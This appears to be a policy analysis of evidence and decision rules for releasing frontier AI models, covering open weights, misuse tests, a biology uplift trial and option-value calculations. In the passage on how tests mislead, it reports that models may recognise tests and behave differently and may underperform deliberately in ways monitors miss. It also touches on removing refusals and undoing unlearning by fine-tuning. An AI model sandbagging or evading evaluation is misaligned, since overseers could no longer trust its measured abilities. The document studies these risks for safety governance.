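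The baseline also moves if developers compare open models with the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. As closed models improve, an open model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview could eventually qualify for the lighter measures, even if hospitals and power companies were no better defended. The framework's fixed limits, called red lines, should prevent the worst cases. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically how risk has accumulated across releases. Developers could let others check that review by reporting how each release compares with the best open model available and with the best open model on a fixed past date.

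### Hosted first, weights later

Several proposals would set conditions on publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues propose publishing the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under a marginal-risk test a developer may only have to show that its model is no more dangerous than what is already available. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also suggests that some weights may eventually be released only to verified users for approved purposes.

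Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model if the risk would remain acceptable even after malicious retraining. The developer limits access to a yellow model, for example by hosting it while evaluating whether to publish the weights, and suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, it is up to defenders and the websites that host copies to respond.

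Thinking Machines describes a gradual release in which a developer first offers the model to a limited group through an interface, then to the public with monitoring, and finally publishes the weights. The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. This gives customers much of what they want from open weights, while the developer can monitor what they train the model to do and cut off their access. Thinking Machines would widen access only when the evidence supports it. It has not yet defined what evidence is enough, but it promised a more detailed framework with "stop conditions".

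Hosting a model before publishing its weights is more useful for giving defenders a head start than for testing whether people will misuse it. Attackers who expect the weights in a few months have good reason to wait, since they can then work without monitoring. Little observed misuse during the hosted stage is therefore even weaker evidence of low risk than it would be in a programme like Glasswing. The stage also ends early if the weights leak, as Stable Diffusion's did.

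Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters, as quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

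Z.ai's two-week delay matters more as a precedent than for the time it gave defenders. If defenders fix half of their remaining flaws every six months, the hypothetical rate used earlier, they would fix only about 5 percent in two weeks. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, so it was closer to a timed release than to one that depended on test results. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, so users would be able to remove any refusals it had added during the delay.

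### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. The filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks.

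Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. Researchers have broken some of the best methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Filtering training data has limits too. A model that lacks a dangerous fact can still use it if a search tool or the user supplies it, and nobody knows exactly which documents produce which abilities. Partial filtering may also have little effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but in the gpt-oss study the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

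Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model has to learn from its training data. A model that writes and debugs software well already has many of the skills needed to find security flaws, so filtering out hacking manuals may achieve less. Developers can at least avoid training models specifically to find vulnerabilities, but Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to do this.

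### What makers published about the open models of late 2026

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a hacking test that measures how well a model finds known flaws. It scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered that model's score by passing many hacking requests to a weaker model. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, another hacking test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights only after two weeks of evaluation with the partners.

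These scores let outsiders see how close an open model has come to the closed ones, but they don't show what GLM-5.3 could do after an attacker retrained it. Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework in November in which they called a test for this a necessary step before an open release. Z.ai's next release will be a good check on whether the company follows its own advice.

The argument for worst-case tests is also stronger than it was for gpt-oss, because open models have become much more capable. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and compared the model with 12 others. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6, GPT-5.5 at 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8. The best closed model, Opus 5.5, scored 85.3.

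In May, OpenAI still required identity checks before customers could use GPT-5.5 for some security work. By December, anyone could download a model that scored higher than GPT-5.5 on Amazon's programming test, though ordinary programming scores are only rough evidence of hacking ability. Comparing such a model with o3, as OpenAI usefully did in 2025, would help little in judging whether it is safe to publish.

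## How much do the available tests reveal about misuse?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm people would do with it. Most tests measure something else, such as how well the model answers questions about viruses, and the developer has to infer the harm from the results. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the one that needs the least inference.

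| Rank | Kind of evidence | What a worrying result shows | What a reassuring result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of actual misuse | Someone has used the model to do harm | Little, because misusers hide and disasters are rare |
| 2 | Controlled trials in people | The model helps people like the participants | The help is below some limit, if the trial is large enough |
| 3 | Tests of safeguards | Attackers can get past them | These testers could not, in the time they had |
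| 4 | Expert red-teaming | Specialists find the model useful for planning an attack | A few specialists did not |
| 5 | Benchmark scores | The model has some knowledge or skill that an attacker needs | The model probably lacks it |
| 6 | Forecasts | Informed people expect harm | Informed people expect little harm |

The ranking fits biological weapons best. In hacking, a benchmark task can be the dangerous act itself, so benchmark results should rank much higher. The best evidence also tends to come last. A developer can run most benchmarks quickly, but a trial takes months, and records of misuse exist only after a release.

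### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images about laboratory work on viruses. The model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

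Benchmarks were most useful when models still did badly on them. A high score is harder to interpret because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates how well each question separates strong from weak candidates. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about current models. Recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which are thought to matter more for real risks.

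Comparisons with experts can also overstate a model's abilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, relies heavily on writing code, which may have caused its human comparison group to underperform. Biologists using their normal tools might have done better.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helps. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

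Red-teamers notice things that a benchmark wouldn't score. These red-teamers found that the model was too optimistic about its plans, guessed some figures and made order-of-magnitude errors. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes. But if three chemists disagree this much, the overall rating depends heavily on whom the company invited.

Red-teaming usually lacks a comparison group too. In another exercise, Anthropic's partner paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the work of the three teams with general microbiologists from that of the two with plant-disease specialists. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but this couldn't be checked because every team had it.

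### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a comparison group that used only the internet and 77 to a group that also used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

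Participants worked in four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

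Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). However, about 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices get much more help from AI with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The reported 4.16-fold improvement is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 57 participants for that study and only eight and ten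 for two earlier laboratory trials.

The US standards agency, NIST, had warned two years earlier in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

One explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that is the main barrier, better models may help novices only a little. Another explanation is that the 2025 models gave bad advice, in which case newer models could help much more.

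In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA fragments for the assembly task, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Their success rate was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count, so hands-on skill may have been a smaller barrier than it first appeared.

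The 29 may also have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The trial is some evidence against this, since 94 percent of the novices failed even with a stocked laboratory. But they had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using AI, and could not study between sessions. A determined attacker could spend much longer, but would also have to obtain the materials and combine the separate tasks.

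### Why a null result settles little

The trial found no significant difference between the groups in completing the three tasks, but it was too small to show that AI made no difference. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For every 100 novices who would succeed with the internet alone, between 24 and 262 might succeed with AI.

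Active Site planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore probably have failed to detect an effect of that size.

The trial alone doesn't support either releasing a model or delaying it, though a company could cite the 0.79 to justify release or the 2.62 to justify delay. The right choice depends on the company's other evidence, its rule for unclear results and how much harm it would expect at the upper end of the interval.

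The result did rule out some of the larger effects people had expected. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group, or about 21 people, would succeed, but only four did. After seeing how few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though they had not planned this analysis.

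Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. If a share *p* of each group succeeds and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of success rates is roughly √(2(1 − *p*)/(*np*)). If AI makes no difference and 6.6 percent succeed either way, the trial would need about 620 people per group, eight times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90 percent chance of excluding a doubling from the confidence interval. If half of the novices succeeded, about 44 per group would be enough. Easier tasks can therefore make a trial far more informative, but they are less like the work of building a weapon.

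Some developers run trials that are much too small for this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, compares Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3. Ten novices used each model to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without entering a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Even if all ten Beam users had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 26 percent, by the same reasoning as the upper bound for Glasswing's partners. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

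### Tests of safeguards, forecasts and records of misuse

Trials without safeguards measure what a model could help people do, and tests of safeguards measure how much of that help an attacker can get. The safeguard tests rank fairly high in how much they reveal about misuse because testers can safely attack the same system that the public will use.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) compared six configurations of safeguards for biology assistants. It measured how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate requests, how well they distinguished similar requests of different risk, how accurately the assistants answered ordinary biology questions, and how often correct answers to hazardous questions got through. Two of the six passed. A refusal rate alone would be too coarse, because a system can reach a high rate by blocking everyone. But even these fuller measurements don't show what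 a person could do with the answers.

Forecasts combine all the available evidence but may be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results were known. The median prediction for the AI group was about five times too high. The virologists' median was the least accurate, at 40 percent, and the superforecasters' was the most accurate, at 16 percent.

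The same people estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged 200-fold, from 0.005 to 1 percent. When Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results, most of those who answered again left their estimate unchanged or lowered it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

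Records of actual misuse are the most direct evidence, and one well-documented case of serious harm can outweigh many reassuring tests. A lack of recorded cases is much less informative. For example, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited very few of the flaws it traced to Anthropic, but that doesn't show how many attacks were carried out with a model's help. A developer also sees only misuse of its own service, and only while its monitoring works.

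For rare disasters, even perfect records would take a long time to be useful. If a model raised the yearly chance of a major outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, the chance of a year without one would fall only from 99.7 to 99.3 percent, so a single year without an outbreak would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't raised the risk.

### How tests mislead

A test underestimates a model if the testers don't get its best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in a log of changes to its safety framework that some of its tests had left out basic techniques. These included best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best, and prompting the model to write out a chain of thought.

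Anthropic also completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it did not design the tests to establish the safety margin that its policy mentioned for larger models. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic then began tracking gaps in elicitation and extended the interval between tests to six months so its staff wouldn't have to rush. In 2026 it ran several of Mythos 5.1's biology tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic didn't think this affected its conclusions. Elicitation still takes work, but a newer difficulty is that Anthropic's models do so well on some tests that the results reveal little about their remaining limits.

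A test is saturated when it is too easy to show the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and still couldn't establish an upper limit. Those tasks concerned software and AI research, but tests of misuse have the same problem. In Anthropic's test of manipulative influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 that didn't refuse requests scored within the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

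A model can score higher on a test if it saw the questions in training, and OpenAI suspected this had happened with Astra's hacking results. OpenAI has since built a biology test from unpublished work. Seven academics supplied 21 private experimental results, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The test avoids memorised answers, but 21 results is a small sample, and the questions will lose their value if the academics publish them.

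Scores can also be wrong because a test doesn't measure what matters. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments to get past DNA suppliers' screening. The test's automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a functioning virus.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, but it might have been missed because the model, like Astra, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning.

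A different weakness of trials in people is that their results can be out of date before anyone reads them. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models launched while it was under way. Google used preliminary results from the trial as evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, although the participants had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researcher proposed running such trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. Between trials, companies would keep running benchmarks on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards if a trial shows more risk than expected, so it would not work for models with published weights, which need worst-case tests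 before release.

### Why hacking is easier to test than biology

Testers can let a model attack real software on their own machines. A model that breaks in, as Astra did with a hardened browser, clearly has the ability. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold for hacking but not the main threshold. The 13 failures are weaker evidence than the 11 successes, because another team with better tools might get the same model to solve some of the challenges it failed.

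Past attacks also help developers estimate the damage misuse could cause. Google studied more than ten of the most harmful cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It asked specialists how much each stage had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI might automate. The study connects test results to real events, but it doesn't show how many people will attack or how quickly defenders will respond.

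For biological weapons, developers can test only parts of the work, such as knowledge, planning and harmless laboratory tasks, and must then infer whether someone could combine those parts. They also have little history to check their estimates against. Google calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention.

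That uncertainty leaves more room for judgement. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the company's main threshold for these weapons, but later decided it had not. Google then changed its method to assess real-world harm more directly. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached under the old method, though it did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark about assembling DNA. The new method may well be better, but outsiders can't check that from the published results.

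Anthropic made a similar judgement in June, when it decided that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Which findings should start or end a delay

A direct demonstration of a dangerous ability should delay release unless adequate safeguards are already in place. One working attack on well-protected software is enough, even if the model fails on other targets. A jailbreak that unlocks such an ability in the complete system should also delay release, as should a confirmed case of serious misuse that the current safeguards would not stop.

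Developers shouldn't wait for an equivalent demonstration in biology. They should delay a release when they can no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability and don't yet have the safeguards such a model would need. A company with strong safeguards ready may not need to delay. Anthropic, for instance, treats its recent models as able to help people make known weapons, without claiming to have proved it. Safeguards can take months to build, so the METR article advises companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need.

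Evidence should end a delay only if it addresses the concern that started it. A low score on another benchmark does not make a working exploit less dangerous. Failed attacks on the complete system by several skilled teams are much better evidence, if the developer reports how hard the teams tried. For a hosted model, a large trial could also end a delay over biological misuse. The upper bound of its confidence interval would have to fall below a limit set in advance, and the participants would have to use a model at least as capable as the one awaiting release. Active Site's trial can't end such a delay for a model from late 2026.

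A null result from a small trial should not start or end a delay, because it is compatible with both a large benefit to attackers and none. The same applies to another high score on a virology test that earlier models had already passed, one expert's rating, a refusal rate measured without the other safeguards, or a few months without incident among vetted users. Forecasts vary too much to settle whether to release a model, but they can help developers choose which evidence to collect. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study would roughly double their estimate of outbreak risk if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, so repeating the trial with current models could change informed opinion.

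## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Every delay has a downside, so before waiting, a developer has to judge whether the evidence could be valuable enough to justify it. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in the 1970s while studying the permanent loss of natural environments. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that someone who may soon learn more should be slower to take irreversible actions. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

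### The value of keeping a choice open

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument using the example of a tract of land. The owner can develop it now or decide next period, after learning what each use is worth. Development is permanent, so an owner who develops now cannot act on what they learn later.

Let *B*(0) be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and *B*(1) the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. An owner who will learn their values before choosing can expect the average of whichever turns out larger, E[max(*B*(0), *B*(1))]. If the owner has to choose before learning them, the most they can expect is the larger of the two averages, max(E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]). The option value of waiting is the first amount minus the second. It is never negative, and it is zero if nothing the owner could learn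 would change the choice.

The OECD names three conditions for waiting to have option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A delay in which nobody learns anything therefore has no option value, though it may still give defenders time to fix flaws. Similarly, Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

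Waiting for more evidence is also worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a series of steps does not give a firm an option unless it can still choose differently later. If a developer will launch a model whatever its tests find, testing first does not help it decide whether to launch. For this reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting test design from the decision and working back through the possible harms to the abilities worth testing.

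### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Release would bring benefits worth 5 either way, but it would also cause losses of 100 if the model is dangerous. The numbers are invented and the unit doesn't matter, but they count everyone's benefits and losses, not only the developer's.

Releasing the model now is worth 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5 on average. Withholding it is worth 0, so without more evidence the developer should withhold it.

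Now suppose the developer can run a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Clear | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

Release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 5/100, or 5 percent. A clear test result brings the chance below that level and a warning raises it far above, so the developer should release the model only if the test clears it. The test clears the model 83 percent of the time, including the 2 percent of all cases in which the model is dangerous and the test misses it. The expected value of this plan is 0.83 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.15.

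That is 2.15 better than withholding the model, so waiting is worthwhile if it loses less than 2.15 in total. This test provides a little under half the value of a perfect test, which would be worth 4.5 because the developer could release every safe model and no dangerous ones.

After a warning, the developer could still release the model with better safeguards. At a 47 percent chance of danger, the safeguards would have to cut the loss by 89 percent, from 100 to below about 10.6. A reduction that large is implausible if the weights are published, since users can remove most safeguards, but it may be possible if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

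### If the developer can withdraw access

Suppose the developer instead offers the model through an interface and would limit the loss to 20 by cutting off access soon after harm began. Immediate release is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3. Testing first is worth 0.83 × 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 3.75, so the test adds only 0.75. If the delay reduced the value of testing first by 1, it would be worth waiting before publishing the weights but not before opening the interface.

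Economists have used "option value" for two slightly different quantities. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning, given that one has waited, from the net value of waiting. If the delay reduces value by 1, the test still adds 0.75 to the hosted release, but waiting leaves everyone 0.25 worse off than releasing at once. A company that justifies a delay only by what it may learn has left out the loss from the delay itself.

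So far the evidence has come from a test, but a developer can also learn from releasing the model. Gans (2024) shows how much this matters in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. We can adapt his model to the example by treating the original 5 and 100 as amounts for one period and adding a second period of equal length. Release in the first period still loses 5 on average. If it reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer can withdraw the model if it is dangerous and keep it in use if it is safe, which is worth 4.5 on average in the second period. The total is −0.5, so a slightly smaller chance of danger would justify releasing the model to learn about it. If the developer can't withdraw the model, the total is −10.

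Gans assumes that wide adoption reveals any harm. That is plausible for faults that annoy ordinary customers, but less plausible for misuse, because the people responsible try to hide it. A catastrophic attack would reveal the risk only after doing severe damage.

A developer can also release a model partially. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can develop a little at a time. A small first step may then be better than either waiting or full release. In the economic model of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up as society learns about the risks. Faster technical progress can even be a reason to adopt more slowly, if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity.

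### Which inputs change the answer

The inputs in the table change one at a time. The last column compares the best choice with the test to the best choice without it, including only the downsides of waiting that are listed in the row.

| Change to the example | Release now | Test first, release if clear | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| The test catches 60% of dangerous models | −5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
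| The test clears 70% of safe models | −5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Delay halves the benefit of release | −5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A rival's model would cause 70% of the loss anyway | 2 | 3.55 | 1.55 |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 4 | 4.27 | 0.27 |
| The chance of danger is 20% | −15 | −0.20 | 0 |
| The loss is 20 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| The loss is 1,000 | −95 | −15.85 | 0 |

Releasing a dangerous model does much more harm than holding back a safe one, so catching dangerous models matters more than avoiding false alarms. If a test catches fewer than about 57 percent of dangerous models, even a passing result doesn't justify release, and the developer may as well not run the test. Many current misuse tests may not exceed that rate.

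The rival matters because harm that will happen anyway doesn't count towards the marginal risk of release. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, the value of immediate release rises from −5 to 2. Testing first is still better if it is quick, but the developer no longer has a reason to withhold an untested model indefinitely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* derives a similar tipping point, at which sophisticated attackers can obtain substitutes fast enough that open release becomes better than controlled access. In some cases, though, open release would enable so much misuse by less capable people that controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers can obtain substitutes.

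Benefits to defenders are a weaker argument for immediate release than they first appear. If immediate release let defenders make repairs that they could not make after a delay, those repairs would have to be worth more than 7.15, well above all the model's other benefits, for immediate release to beat testing first. A developer can also get much of that benefit by giving defenders early access during testing. Everyone else still has to wait, and *The Oracle's Gambit* applies a penalty for each week that the public goes without the model. The best period of exclusive access gets shorter as that penalty rises.

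The size of the loss changes the answer most. If the loss is 20, the developer should release the model now unless the burden of testing is small. If it is 100, the developer should test first, and if it is 1,000, the developer should withhold the model even if the test finds no danger. A tenfold change in the chance of danger would affect the value of immediate release as much as a tenfold change in the loss, because only the product of the two matters. But the developer can limit the loss by keeping the ability to withdraw access, while it can't choose how likely its model is to be dangerous.

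### Invented probabilities and other people's losses

The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and the published models also depend on values nobody knows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four release policies across thousands of combinations of assumptions, and each policy is best in some of them. Controlled access is best in about 8 percent of the combinations when the assumed ranges are narrow and 32 percent when they are wide. *The Oracle's Gambit* also assumes a cost of delay. Because real costs are hard to observe, its authors picked a value from the range in which the developer faces a real trade-off.

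But the developer doesn't need an exact probability. With the original loss and test, testing first is best whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.7 and 19 percent. If the delay adds a loss of 1, the range narrows to between 2 and 15 percent. The calculation is most useful for finding out which disagreements would change the decision. Two people who put the chance at 3 and 12 percent, for example, would both choose to test first in either case.

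This calculation is much less useful when the possible loss is extreme. If a dangerous model would cause losses of 10,000, the test would have to catch 99.6 percent of dangerous models before passing it justified release. Anyone could block any release by imagining a large enough disaster, or argue for release by imagining an equally large disaster that only widespread access to the model would prevent. The answer then depends almost entirely on which disaster people choose to include.

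The company making the decision also doesn't bear most of the loss. Suppose it pays for a tenth of the damage but keeps the whole benefit. After a warning, release would still be worth 5 − 0.47 × 10 = 0.3 to the company on average, even though the model has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) conclude that without regulation, developers are unlikely to reduce such risks as much as society would want.

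A company can also be too restrictive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it improves security. A developer doesn't lose money when a hospital that was never a customer fails to find a flaw. The bias towards release is probably stronger when a company is competing for users, but its own estimate of the best policy deserves some suspicion whether it favors release or restriction.

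### Rules that avoid a single probability

Many industries limit risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, a common approach is for operators to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth.

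Such a limit is one answer to the problem of extreme losses. A company has to stay under it however large the benefits, so it can't justify a high chance of disaster by predicting enormous profits. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend against letting estimates of AI risk determine decisions, because the estimates are too unreliable. A strict limit on estimated risk would also reward companies for producing low estimates. They suggest using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds, because developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. Developers can give risk estimates more weight if the estimates improve.

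Schuett and Anderljung, two of the paper's three authors, took the same position with three colleagues in comments on NIST's draft guideline. All five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but gave their own views. The draft had advised developers to decide on deployment by comparing estimated risk with a limit, but the five wanted estimates to be one input among several. They also proposed that developers not publish the weights of a model more capable than every existing one, a rule that requires no probability estimate.

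People who use a capability threshold still have to judge probability and loss, but they do so when they set the threshold. This is an advantage if they set it before they know which model it will hold back.

Strict precaution means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, the worst outcome of release is −95 and the worst outcome of withholding is 0, so the developer withholds the model. It would do the same even if it could withdraw access. No realistic test would change the decision either, because a clear result could be wrong. The rule gives no weight to the benefits people lose when the model is withheld.

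Minimax regret does count those benefits. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice the developer could have made knowing the truth. The developer picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table's figures for testing are averages over the possible test results.

| Policy | Regret if the model is safe | Regret if dangerous, weights published | Regret if dangerous, access withdrawn early |
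|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 95 | 15 |
| Withhold | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, release if clear | 0.5 | 19 | 3 |

For published weights, the largest regret is 95 for releasing now, 5 for withholding and 19 for testing first, so under minimax regret the developer should withhold the model. For access that the developer can withdraw, the figures are 15, 5 and 3, so it should test first. Expected value favoured testing first in both cases, before counting losses from delay. The two rules give different answers for published weights because minimax regret doesn't take into account that the model is probably safe. Minimax regret would favour testing first only if the test caught at least about 95 percent of dangerous models. A developer that wants to publish weights after an ordinary test is therefore relying heavily on its estimate of a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and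 should be able to defend that estimate.

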